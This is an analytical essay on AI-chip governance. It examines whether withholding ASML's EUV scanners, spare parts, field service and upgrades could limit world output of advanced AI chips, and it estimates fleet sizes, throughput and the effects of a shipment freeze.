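# ASML's EUV machines and their servicing as a means of limiting world output of advanced chips

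## EUV scanners, ASML and the three things it could withhold

Chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print the finest layers of the most advanced computer chips, including almost all the leading chips for artificial intelligence. Only ASML, a Dutch manufacturer based in Veldhoven, sells the machines. It also installs, repairs and upgrades them, and supplies their spare parts. A government that could direct ASML would therefore have some control over how many advanced chips the world makes. The extent of that control, and how soon it took effect, would depend on what ASML stopped supplying.

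Writers on AI governance have proposed using ASML to limit the output of AI chips, sometimes through a treaty. They start from the observation that governments can detect computing power, count it and deny access to it, and that its supply chain is very concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, credits this observation to Sastry and colleagues (2024).

### How a scanner prints a chip

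A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a disc of silicon, the wafer. For each layer, a chip factory (a fab) deposits a film of material, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto the coating, and etches away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. The projecting step is called lithography. ASML's *Lithography principles* describes a lithography machine as essentially a projector. Light takes on the pattern of a master copy, the mask, and optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer. The wafer then moves a little and the machine prints the next copy. Engineers call the machine a scanner because it sweeps the image across the wafer instead of flashing it all at once.

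How fine a pattern it can print follows from the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML's *Rayleigh criterion equation* gives as

CD = k₁ · λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k₁ covers the rest of the process, such as the chemistry of the coating and the tuning of the mask, and has a physical lower limit of 0.25. A chipmaker whose k₁ is already near that limit needs a higher NA or a shorter wavelength to print smaller features.

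The older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion, uses laser light of 193 nanometres. The numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, but ASML got past that limit in 2003 by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* gives 1.35 for its best DUV machines. With k₁ at 0.25, the formula then gives a smallest feature of about 36 nanometres. ASML's *Light and lasers* lists 38 nanometres as the smallest for this wavelength, so DUV features could not get much smaller.

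EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, more than 14 times shorter than the light in the most advanced DUV scanners. EUV optics also have a much smaller numerical aperture (NA), 0.33 on the standard machines, so the features they print are only about three and a half times finer. Engineers call the standard machines Low-NA to distinguish them from the newer High-NA machines, which have an aperture of 0.55. High-NA prints features 1.7 times smaller than Low-NA in a single exposure, and so fits 2.9 times as many transistors into the same area, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE*.

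| | DUV immersion | Low-NA EUV | High-NA EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 193 nm | 13.5 nm | 13.5 nm |
| Numerical aperture | 1.35 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Floor from the formula (k₁ = 0.25) | 36 nm | 10 nm | 6 nm |
| Finest single-exposure feature | 38 nm | about 13 nm | 8 nm |
| Optics | lenses, with water above the wafer | mirrors in a vacuum | mirrors in a vacuum |

DUV immersion can still go below 38 nanometres if the fab splits a layer across several masks and exposes the wafer several times. Each extra exposure adds steps, cost and chances of misalignment, so the commercial case for EUV is that it can pattern the same layer in a single exposure. Because fabs have this alternative, EUV is not strictly indispensable, which matters a good deal for any attempt to restrict it.

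High-NA machines have mattered little for output so far. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 records revenue from four that year, all for customers' research facilities, and states that ASML expected the type to begin supporting volume production in 2027. A limit on output would mostly have to deal with Low-NA machines.

To make EUV light, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin, each about 25 microns across, into a chamber at 70 metres a second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake, and a much stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that emits the light. This happens 50,000 times a second. A mirror called the collector, shaped like the inside of a headlamp, then gathers the light, as Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* describes.

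Most materials, including glass, absorb EUV, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and be directed by mirrors. Each mirror has more than 100 thin layers and is polished to a smoothness of less than one atom. The light picks up the pattern by reflecting off the mask, and more mirrors then shrink the image and project it onto the wafer. The mask and wafer sit on separate stages that move in opposite directions. In the podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel puts their acceleration at around nine times that of gravity. Each sweep prints a rectangle of 26 by 33 millimetres, and the scanner repeats it dozens of times to cover the wafer, completing one EUV pass. The next layer must align with the last to within about 3 nanometres.

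Fabs use EUV only for the layers that need it. Patel counts about 70 masks for a wafer of "3-nanometre" logic, the trade name for a recent generation of processors. Of these, 20 are for EUV machines and the other 50 or so are for DUV machines.

### Why there is only one seller

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the sellers' market shares. A market with one seller scores the maximum, 100 squared or 10,000, and American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Akimitsu finds that leading-edge lithography scores 10,000.

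ASML came out of the electronics company Philips in 1984 (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*), and it has bought its optics from the German firm Zeiss since the late 1980s. It still has two competitors in DUV, Canon and Nikon of Japan, but neither sells an EUV scanner. This is partly because the technology took so long to develop, which would also put a new entrant far behind. ASML says its latest light source took 25 years of engineering. It introduced the Low-NA platform in 2013 and shipped the first machine for high-volume manufacturing in 2018, and Patel dates real mass production to about 2020.

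It would also have trouble finding parts. Zeiss is the only supplier of the mirrors, illuminators and collectors, under an exclusive arrangement with ASML. The light source comes from San Diego, from an ASML division that grew out of the American firm Cymer. Outside suppliers provide about 80% of what goes into ASML's machines, and many EUV components have a single maker because they are too specialised for a second one to pay its way. A rival would have to reproduce much of that network along with the scanner itself, all for a market of some 70 machines a year. (The same dependence gives Washington and Berlin a possible hold on ASML.)

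To limit chip output, a government would probably have to block the supply of EUV scanners, because the gentler option of raising their price would have little effect. Patel measures output in gigawatts of AI chips, where one gigawatt is enough chips to fill a data centre that draws that much power. He estimates that the EUV scanners needed to produce a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the gigawatt itself, and the scanners keep printing chips for years afterwards. Even doubling their price would add little to the total cost. Akimitsu makes the more general point that inputs of this kind are such a small share of the final cost that the threat lies in losing them altogether.

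### Who buys the machines, and for what

The main buyers are five chipmakers, and so short a list would make a limit easier to administer. TSMC of Taiwan, ASML's largest customer, makes processors designed by other companies, above all Nvidia. Samsung of South Korea makes both processors and memory, and Intel of the United States makes processors. SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make memory. heise online's *EUV Lithography* names the same five as the firms that stand to gain from ASML's next, stronger light source.

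ASML says that it has never shipped an EUV system to China, although customers there accounted for 29.1% of its sales in 2025. In 2019 the Dutch government withdrew the licence to export the most advanced machines there. This is the main precedent for using EUV as a means of control, but it only partly applies to a worldwide limit. It shows that a Dutch licensing decision can stop sales of new scanners to a country that has none. A worldwide limit would fall on companies that already own hundreds of scanners between them, and the Chinese ban provides no evidence about controlling machines already installed.

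An AI accelerator, the kind of chip that trains and runs large models, combines logic dies, which do the calculating, with high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked dies of ordinary memory (DRAM). Akimitsu finds that three firms supply essentially all of this stacked memory. Processor makers and memory makers both use EUV. For a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, Patel estimates 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of older 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of DRAM. At 20 passes each, the 3-nanometre wafers take 1.1 million of the roughly 2 million EUV passes in total. If the 5-nanometre wafers also take 20 each, which is a generous assumption, nearly 800,000 passes are left for memory. That is between four and five per memory wafer, and about two fifths of the total.

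A limit that covered TSMC but not the memory makers would therefore leave out a large share of EUV work. The memory share may also be easier to move back to DUV, since a fab would have to replace four or five layers instead of 20. But ASML reports that memory makers adopted more EUV in 2025 as the cost per exposure fell.

### New machines, service and upgrades

World EUV output is roughly the number of scanners times the share of time they run times the wafers each one prints per hour. New machines increase the number of scanners, spare parts and field service (maintenance, repair and calibration by ASML's engineers, at the customer's fab or remotely) keep them running, and upgrades raise the hourly rate. ASML supplies all three, and a government could in principle cut off any one of them without the others.

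ASML could withhold new scanners. Patel estimates that 250 to 300 EUV scanners were installed in fabs before this year's deliveries. He expects about 70 more in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. His forecast may already be too low. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, and that customers kept raising their forecasts even so. If those percentages apply to EUV, yearly output would pass 100 scanners in 2028.

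A halt to shipments would stop the fleet of EUV scanners from growing, but it would not remove any existing machines. About 95% of the systems that ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Judging the effect of a halt therefore requires evidence of how much of the chip output that the industry expects in the coming years depends on scanners that ASML has not yet delivered.

Scanners need upkeep to last, which the 95% figure does not show. ASML's own example of a long-lived machine is the PAS 5500, a DUV-era model from the early 1990s. Nearly all of them are still running, and about ten years ago the company set up a programme to keep them going until at least 2035. Its engineers redesign circuit boards whose components no longer exist and reverse-engineer parts whose documentation is missing, while the people who knew the machines retire. An EUV scanner is far more complicated,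 and some of its parts wear out in normal use.

ASML warns investors that customers may do more of the servicing themselves or hire other firms to do it. The warning is about commercial risk and covers all its products, but a fab under embargo would try the same things. The effect of withholding parts and service therefore depends on how far and how fast the machines' running time would fall without ASML's engineers and parts, once fabs had done all they could with their own staff, their stocks and parts from machines they were willing to sacrifice.

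Upgrades get much less attention than the other two, which seems a mistake. The NXE:3800E, the current Low-NA model, prints 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than the model before it. In 2025 ASML finished bringing machines already in fabs up to the 3800E's full specification, and it sells upgrade packages for older systems. A 37% gain across a fleet of 275 scanners would add as much capacity as about 100 extra machines, more than ASML now makes in a year. The real gain would be lower, because much of the improvement came from a new bottom module with faster wafer stages, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*, and it is doubtful that every older scanner could take one. ASML has also demonstrated a light source of 1,000 watts, about twice the power that Patel gives for current ones, and it sees a clear path to 1,500.

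ASML's accounts combine upgrades and maintenance under one heading, "Installed Base Management", so they do not show how much each brings in. heise online's *Lithography systems* puts the combined figure for DUV and EUV at €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of all revenue. The total rose by 26.2% in a year, and *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* lists upgrades to Low-NA scanners among the causes, along with a larger installed base and heavier use of the machines.

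For upgrades, the evidence has to show how much output could still grow without new scanners, and whether a regulator could tell an upgrade from a repair. ASML does both, and can do them in a single job, for example by replacing a fab's failing light source with a more powerful one.

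## How many AI chips the existing machines can print

Any limit would start from what the EUV scanners already in fabs can print. Estimates of that output differ by a factor of two or more. Most of the difference comes from how heavily fabs use the machines, and little from how many machines there are.

### The installed base and its owners

Nobody publishes a full count of EUV scanners in use. Patel's March 2026 estimate of 250 to 300 can be checked against ASML's shipments. *EUV Industrialization*, a set of ASML conference slides (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), counts 190 production-model scanners shipped by the end of March 2023. ASML probably shipped another 27 to 40 in the rest of 2023, depending on whether it kept to the slow pace of the first quarter or returned to its 2022 pace. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives 48 for 2025, and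 ASML (2025) expected that year's number to be about the same as the year before, which suggests about 48 for 2024 as well. Total shipments by the end of 2025 were therefore roughly 315 to 325.

Not all of those would have been printing chips. Some go to research, and a new scanner can take up to six months to install and calibrate, according to Cutress's *TSMC* (2020). The two counts are therefore fairly consistent, though the top of Patel's range looks safer than the bottom. The middle of the range, 275, is slightly low and leaves out 2026 deliveries, which would add another quarter.

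TSMC says it held 56% of the world's EUV scanners in 2023, up from 42% in 2019 (Shilov, 2024, *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*). That share of 275 machines would be about 154. TSMC's share may now be slipping a little, since Lapedus, in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, expects it to buy just under half of the Low-NA scanners that ASML sells in 2027.

The other owners have far fewer scanners. TrendForce (2025), citing a Korean press report, says SK Hynix has about 20, some of them for research, and plans to add about 20 more by 2027. That would give it at least as many as Intel, so Intel must have about 40 or slightly fewer. Micron has the fewest of the five. According to *ASML May Benefit More From the AI Memory War Than TSMC* (Castellano, 2026), its purchases rise from one in 2023 to eight by 2027. This leaves perhaps 50 or 60 scanners for research institutes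 and Samsung, which TrendForce ranks second.

According to Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*, ten High-NA machines were running at four customers in 2026, and by mid-July they had together exposed 1.35 million wafers since the first one started. The Low-NA fleet exposes that many in less than a week.

### From scanners to gigawatts

A fleet's yearly output of EUV passes is

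passes per year = scanners × wafers per hour × 8,760 × availability

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and availability is the share of them in which a scanner is able to print. Dividing the result by the number of EUV passes each wafer needs gives the number of wafers.

Patel assumes that a scanner processes 75 wafers an hour and is available 90% of the time. At that rate, it makes 75 × 8,760 × 0.9, or about 590,000, passes a year. At 20 passes per wafer, that is enough for about 29,600 wafers of 3-nanometre logic a year, or about 2,500 a month.

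Supplying a gigawatt of Rubin chips a year takes about 2 million EUV passes. At 590,000 passes per scanner per year, that requires 3.4 scanners working all year, which Patel rounds up to three and a half. On that basis, 275 scanners could print about 80 gigawatts of AI chips a year if the world's fabs stopped using EUV for everything else, including phone and PC chips.

The number of passes per wafer is a fairly minor source of error. Live in the Future's *ASML Just Announced 30% More EUV Capacity* (2026), a blog post, repeats estimates of about 25 EUV layers for the first version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process and 19 for a cheaper later one. Using 25 instead of 20 would raise the passes per gigawatt by 14%. The number of wafers per hour matters far more, and Patel assumes about a third of ASML's rating for its current model.

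### Why 75 wafers an hour when ASML promises 220

The rating of 220 holds under favourable conditions, which Maas and colleagues list as a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, 96 full fields on each wafer, and a clean collector. The dose is the light energy that the coating receives, and a field is one printed rectangle. In a working fab, tin from the light source gradually dirties the collector, so less light reaches the wafer.

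Fabs may also need a higher dose, because very small features require enough light to even out random variation in where the photons land. A scanner delivers a higher dose by moving the wafer more slowly. ASML rates an older model, the NXE:3400C, at 170 wafers an hour at 20 millijoules and 135 at 30. Each wafer takes about 21 seconds at the lower dose and 27 at the higher, so ten extra millijoules add about five and a half seconds. If the time keeps rising at that rate, a wafer would take 43 seconds at a dose of 60, and the same machine would print only 83 an hour. This is a crude model, but it shows that dose alone could account for much of the gap.

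The fleet also includes older machines such as the NXE:3600D, the model before the current one, which is rated at 160 wafers per hour. A working scanner may still stand idle while it waits for wafers from an earlier step or while engineers change the mask or run test wafers.

Patel states his 75 without deriving it, so it needs checking against other evidence. *ASML to Ship 30 EUV Scanners in 2019* (Shilov, 2019) reports ASML's own planning rule: a fab needs one EUV scanner per EUV layer for every 45,000 or so wafers it starts each month. That is about 540,000 passes per scanner per year, within 10% of Patel's figure. ASML's newest scanner at the time was rated at 155 wafers an hour, so the rule assumed about 40% of the rated output, averaged over every hour of the year. A large discount from the rating is therefore normal.

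Actual output has been lower still. In the slides, the cumulative number of wafers exposed on EUV machines rises from 59 million at the end of 2021 to 111 million at the end of 2022. The fleet grew from 127 to 181 scanners that year and averaged about 151, so each made around 345,000 passes. Allowing every new scanner six months to start up raises the average to about 415,000. However, fifty-one scanners passed half a million wafers that year, and the best one averaged more than 2,900 a day for a week, a rate that would exceed a million a year if a fab could sustain it.

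TSMC's more recent output allows another test of how many passes a scanner makes in a year. *Methodology*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates from TSMC's revenue that it made about 1.28 million 3-nanometre wafers and 2.17 million 5-nanometre wafers in 2025. If each 3-nanometre wafer needed 20 passes and each 5-nanometre wafer needed 10 to 20, the total was between 47 and 69 million passes. If TSMC had 56% of a fleet averaging 250 scanners, each of its scanners made between 340,000 and 490,000 passes that year. The true rate must have been somewhat higher, because the estimate omits test wafers, early 2-nanometre production and the older processes that use a few EUV layers.

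| Basis | Passes per scanner per year | Scanners per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year from 275 scanners, all used for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| World average, 2022 | 345,000 | 5.8 | 47 |
| World average, 2022, allowing for start-up | 415,000 | 4.8 | 57 |
| TSMC, 2025, from wafer estimates | 340,000–490,000 | 4.1–5.9 | 47–67 |
| ASML's planning rule | 540,000 | 3.7 | 74 |
| Patel | 590,000 | 3.4 | 81 |
| Best week of 2022, sustained all year | 1,060,000 | 1.9 | 146 |

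Patel's figure looks reasonable for a well-run fab with a full order book, but optimistic for the whole fleet's record so far. When judging a limit, what fabs could do matters more than what they did in 2022. The average was low partly because demand was weak. In the first quarter of 2023 the yearly rate per scanner dropped to about 280,000, and the machines are unlikely to have suddenly got worse. Fabs that could no longer buy scanners would have a strong incentive to use this spare capacity, so a regulator would do better to plan on Patel's figure, or a higher one, than on the historical average.

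Output per scanner has probably risen since then as well. ASML said in July 2025 that its customers would add about 30% more EUV capacity that year than in 2024 with roughly the same number of new machines, because the new ones were faster. TSMC doubled the wafers it got from each scanner per day between 2019 and 2023, and credited changes to the dose, the coating and the protective film over the mask. A chipmaker can keep making such improvements without ASML. Patel says he leaves throughput gains out of his estimate for simplicity.

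### AI's share of EUV use

AI chips take a minority of EUV passes. *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026), a summary of research by the energy-data company Enverus, puts AI's share at 20–25% in 2025 and about 30% by 2030. At Patel's rates, 20–25% of the passes from 275 scanners would be enough to make 16 to 20 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year.

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre wafers in 2025, but more than 90% of its high-bandwidth memory by value. They also used more than 90% of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the packaging process that joins the memory to the processors. Most of the wafers went into other products, such as phones, PCs and networking equipment.

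The 90% figure for memory is not AI's share of all the EUV passes that memory makers perform, because high-bandwidth memory is only one kind of DRAM. Even at SK Hynix, it brought in only about 40% of DRAM revenue in late 2024, and it probably took a smaller share of the wafers because it sells at a premium.

These estimates are hard to reconcile with Haubert's 20–25%. Epoch AI puts the supply of advanced logic at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, and the four designers' 12% share of that is about 400,000. At 10 to 20 passes each, those wafers needed 4 to 8 million passes. For Rubin, memory adds about two thirds as many passes again. If the same proportion held for all four designers' chips, the total was 7 to 13 million. A fleet averaging 250 scanners would have made 86 million passes in 2025 at the 2022 rate, or 148 million at Patel's rate, so the four designers' chips accounted for between 5%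 and 15% of the fleet's passes.

Haubert writes of "the AI ecosystem", which could well include more than accelerators. The ordinary processors in AI servers, their network chips and their main memory all need EUV too. Epoch AI also leaves out smaller designers, including Microsoft, Meta and Tesla. Adding all of these could bring the share to 20%. But then the share no longer converts directly into gigawatts of accelerators, and the 16 to 20 gigawatts above would be too high for 2025.

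The share is rising quickly, whatever it was in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) expects AI to take a larger part of advanced logic as designs such as Rubin move to the 3-nanometre process. In Patel's interview, the host cites Patel's projection that Nvidia will have around 70% or more of 3-nanometre capacity by 2027. Even if worldwide capacity stayed at its late-2025 level of about 1.8 million wafers a year, Nvidia would get 1.25 million of them. Making those wafers and the memory to match would take between 20% and 35% of all EUV passes in 2027. Haubert's figure of 30% for all AI in 2030 seems low compared with that range for Nvidia alone.

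The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing faster than any of these shares. It has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Some of that growth comes from better designs and needs no extra EUV passes. For instance, between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google AI chips that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65%, while their total computing power doubled. A fixed number of EUV passes would therefore limit the number of chips more tightly than their total computing power.

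### Sixty gigawatts or 25 in 2030

The published estimates for 2030 conflict. Patel expects 700 scanners by then. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, they could print 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they printed nothing else, or 60 gigawatts if AI chips took up 30% of their capacity, the share Haubert uses. But Haubert's own base case is 25 gigawatts, within a range of 18 to 35.

Timing explains a little of the difference. Patel's figure of 700 is for the end of the decade, and scanners that arrive late in 2030 will print almost nothing that year. With about 100 deliveries a year and six months to set each one up, perhaps 600 would be working on average that year, which reduces the 60 gigawatts to 51.

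Output per scanner explains more of the difference. If those 600 scanners averaged only 345,000 passes, as in 2022, the result would be 31 gigawatts, inside Haubert's range. But it is hard to believe that seven or eight years of faster machines and strong demand would leave the average unchanged.

The two estimates may also cover different things. If accelerators and their memory received only half of the passes that Enverus assigns to AI, 60 gigawatts would become 30 with no other change. The estimates may also measure power differently. Patel means a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, which includes power for cooling and other equipment, whereas Haubert gives gigawatts of "AI chip production". If Enverus counts only the electricity that the chips draw, its figure for the same chips would be lower.

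The chips made in 2030 will not be Rubin chips either. ASML says memory makers plan to use more EUV layers in their coming products. If the number of passes per DRAM wafer doubled, a gigawatt of chips would need about 2.8 million passes, and the total would fall from 60 gigawatts to 43.

The conflict is over how many gigawatts a given share of EUV passes yields. A shortage of packaging, which Haubert names as the main near-term bottleneck, does little to explain it, because the shortage would limit AI's use of EUV along with its output of finished chips, unless fabs kept printing wafers that nobody could package.

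The estimate of 25 gigawatts is harder to defend than the estimate of 60. Patel expects about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity to be added in the United States alone in 2026, and Nvidia's projected 1.25 million wafers in 2027 would be enough for nearly 23 gigawatts of Rubin chips. Haubert's 25 gigawatts is for the whole world in 2030. The 60-gigawatt estimate, however, requires every scanner to be installed and working at Patel's rate from the first day of the year. If AI chips take 30% of EUV passes, 30 to 50 gigawatts seems more plausible than either estimate, and a larger share for AI would raise that range.

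A regulator that knew only how many scanners existed could therefore be wrong about the output of AI chips by a factor of two. To estimate it better, the regulator would need to know how many passes each scanner made and for which products. ASML must already have at least some of the pass counts, since it reports in its slides the total number of wafers exposed on its customers' machines.

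## What stopping new shipments would do

A halt to shipments would stop the EUV fleet from growing, so its effect would be the number of machines ASML would otherwise have added. That number is rising because ASML keeps raising its production plans.

### ASML's plans, and what limits them

In July 2026 ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 Low-NA scanners, up from about 48 shipped in 2025. It planned to add 30% in 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028. These increases would bring capacity to roughly 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, the totals used in that month's investor call (Benzinga, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). In an interview earlier in the year, ASML had promised only "at least" 60 machines for 2026 and 80 for 2027 (MarketBeat, *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Patel forecast in March that ASML would pass 100 a year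 by the end of the decade. With the 2028 increase, it would do so about two years sooner.

By October, Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, was saying that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would still not fully meet demand, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). He said the company was looking for ways to exceed the 30% for 2028. Some customers had already asked about orders for 2029 and 2030.

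The figure for 2027 is fairly firm, since orders had nearly filled that year's EUV capacity by July. The figure of 110 for 2028 is less firm. Roger Dassen, the chief financial officer, said in July that ASML did not yet have orders for that many, and customers can still change their forecasts before delivery (Nordqvist 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). If spending on AI fell, a freeze would block fewer machines than the plan implies.

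Dassen also told investors that 30% more machines in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 deliveries, because the machines will be faster. The 2026 deliveries include some of the older NXE:3600D, rated at 160 wafers an hour. ASML will stop making that model around the end of the year, when it runs out of the Zeiss optics it uses. Most of the 2027 machines will be the NXE:3800E, which ASML has raised from 220 to 230 wafers an hour, and a few will be the upcoming NXE:3800F, specified at 260. The average machine would therefore be about 12% faster than in 2026 (1.45 divided by 1.30), as one would expect if a quarter to a third of the 2026 machines were the old model.

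Factory space does not limit ASML much in the short run. Fouquet said that it could make both increases in its existing cleanrooms. In the same call, Dassen said that ASML is moving prototypes and research machines out of the cabins where it assembles scanners, and is cutting the time each assembly takes (StatementDog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). It is asking suppliers to do the same, and to get the most out of their existing investments in the parts that take longest to make.

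Those parts are the harder limit. Patel thinks each scanner has about 18 precision mirrors and lenses, so making 65 scanners a year takes nearly 1,200 of them, and making 110 takes almost 2,000. He describes the work as artisanal and guesses that Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people doing it. He also thinks suppliers have expanded slowly because they doubt the forecasts of AI demand. But his forecast of ASML's output has turned out too low, so the suppliers may be able to expand faster than he assumed.

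Optics production can be slow to recover after a cut. In 2025 ASML had Zeiss prepare for far fewer immersion DUV scanners. Demand then recovered, but ASML's immersion shipments were weak through the first half of 2026 because the optics had not caught up. A freeze of several years on EUV shipments would presumably do more harm than that one bad forecast, because Zeiss would have little reason to keep specialists making mirrors that nobody could buy.

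ASML could avoid that by continuing to build scanners during a freeze and storing them. But a government that lifted the freeze after two years might release nearly 200 machines at once, and the lost capacity would return within months of installation. A limit meant to have a lasting effect would need to cover production, or at least the stockpile.

### When a freeze would begin to matter

ASML assembles and tests each scanner in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in several planes, then reassembles and retests it. Patel says this takes "many, many months", and Cutress similarly puts installation and calibration at up to six months. Even if ASML shipped nothing after December 2026, scanners shipped late that year would therefore still be adding to output in mid-2027.

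Suppose a freeze begins at the end of 2026, when the world's fabs have 300 EUV scanners. ASML's plan would add 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028, for a total of 495. Under the freeze the total would stay at 300, which is 39% fewer. The starting figure of 300 is a round number chosen for illustration, and it is probably too low. Adding the 65 deliveries of 2026 to the middle of Patel's range gives 340, which would make the shortfall 36%.

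The loss of output comes later than the loss of machines. The table below assumes that deliveries are spread evenly over each year, that each new scanner takes six months to start up, and that ASML would have shipped another 110 scanners in 2029. For simplicity, it counts all 300 existing scanners as working from the first day.

| Year | Average working scanners, no freeze | Average working scanners, freeze | Shortfall |
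|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 311 | 300 | 3% |
| 2028 | 388 | 300 | 23% |
| 2029 | 495 | 300 | 39% |

A freeze would do almost nothing in its first year. If start-up took a full year instead of six months, the shortfall in 2028 would be only 12%. The effect on finished AI chips would come later still, because the wafers have to go through the rest of the fab and then packaging.

The freeze would cut capacity by a larger share than it cuts the number of machines, because the missing scanners would have been faster than the average existing one. If the 300 existing scanners average 175 wafers an hour (a guess, based on ratings of 135 to 230 for the models in use) and the 195 missing ones would have averaged about 240, the freeze would remove about 47% of the rated capacity that fabs would have had at the end of 2028.

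A shortage of buildings could make the early effect smaller. Patel estimates that a fab takes two to three years to build, compared with less than a year for a data centre, and an analyst on the July call said chipmakers were short of cleanroom space in 2026. If new fabs opened late, some of the scanners planned for 2027 would have stood idle even without a freeze. If they opened on time, chipmakers would have paid for buildings they could not equip, giving them a strong reason to fight the freeze or seek exemptions for projects already under way.

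Advance notice would matter less than it does for most embargoes. Buyers normally stock up before a ban, but ASML already sells every scanner it can make and could not build many more with a few months' warning.

### Moving capacity from phones to AI

A freeze would limit the number of scanners, but AI chip output could still grow because AI chips use only a minority of the scanners' capacity. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, 300 scanners could make about 86 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they printed nothing else. With 25% of the capacity, the top of Haubert's range for AI's share in 2025, they would make about 21 gigawatts. Raising that share to 50% would double output to about 43 gigawatts without any new scanners.

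A fleet of 495 scanners with AI's share still at 25% would make about 35 gigawatts. The frozen fleet would match that once AI's share reached 41%. The share would probably rise without a freeze too, and at any given share the freeze would still cut AI output by 39%. But AI output could quite possibly keep growing for several years after shipments stopped.

Patel said in March that the phone and PC industries had no more capacity to give up to AI, and noted that Nvidia was already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. His claim looks wrong for EUV capacity in general. A company can be the largest customer with a modest share, and Epoch AI estimates that the four biggest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of advanced logic wafers in 2025, which leaves a great deal in other products. The claim also fits badly with Patel's own projection that Nvidia will have around 70% of 3-nanometre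 capacity by 2027, which would be hard to reach unless other customers gave some up.

He may well be right about particular production lines. AI already takes nearly all high-bandwidth memory and most of TSMC's advanced packaging, so growth there requires converting or building capacity. Patel himself says packaging is much simpler than chipmaking and has shorter lead times. Fouquet and Dassen say that high-bandwidth stacks and ordinary memory modules use the same underlying DRAM, which suggests that conversion is feasible. They also report that some capacity has recently moved between the two because ordinary memory has become so expensive, so price changes can shift capacity away from AI accelerators as well as towards them.

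Logic and memory production would also have to shift together, since AI chips need both and a DRAM fab cannot easily switch to making processors. If memory makers moved more slowly than TSMC, the shortage of memory would limit AI chip production.

Raising AI's share of EUV use from 25% to 50% would mean cutting other uses by a third. Buyers of phones, laptops and network equipment would bear much of the burden of a freeze and would probably feel it before AI companies did. Buyers of AI capacity can outbid almost anyone for EUV time because scanners are such a small part of the cost of that capacity. A government that wanted to limit AI chips specifically would have to restrict AI's share as well as the number of machines.

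### More output from the same machines

Fabs short of scanners would try to get more from the ones they have, as they are already doing. ASML's revenue from service and upgrades rose from €2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to €3.3 billion in the third, and the company attributes the better-than-expected sales to upgrades. Fouquet says that the upgrade products cover every version of the Low-NA scanner. This partly resolves the doubt about whether old machines can be improved, but it does not mean that they can reach the speed of new ones.

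Many of these upgrades are mainly software. In an interview published with its July results, ASML (2026) says they take little machine time and raise productivity immediately. A new scanner takes months to start up, so a freeze that exempted upgrades would still allow the quickest way to add capacity. A 10% gain across 300 machines adds as much capacity as 30 more scanners, or about four months of deliveries at the pace planned for 2027. ASML plans to release further upgrades in 2027 and 2028.

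Brighter light sources could eventually add much more capacity. ASML expects its 1,000-watt source to allow 330 wafers an hour by 2031. If fabs could bring all 300 frozen machines up to that speed, they would have about as much rated capacity as the 495 scanners in ASML's plan would have without the upgrade. That is an upper bound, since ASML has not shown that it can fit the source and the faster stages it needs to older models. Still, a freeze that allowed every upgrade might lose most of its effect on capacity within about five years.

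Chipmakers can also reduce the number of EUV passes per wafer, as TSMC reportedly did with the later version of its 3-nanometre process. Going back to several DUV exposures for some layers would save more EUV time. DRAM makers have lately been replacing multiple DUV exposures with single EUV exposures because they are cheaper, but a shortage of EUV time would make DUV the better choice again for at least some layers.

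High-NA machines could also save passes. Fouquet says chipmakers report going from three EUV masks to one for some layers. Intel has begun using High-NA for certain layers of its 18A process, with yields matching those of Low-NA machines, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). ASML expected to deliver only four or five High-NA machines in 2026, so the saving would be small under a freeze on both types. If the freeze covered only Low-NA machines, High-NA would be an obvious way around it, because one High-NA exposure can replace up to three Low-NA exposures.

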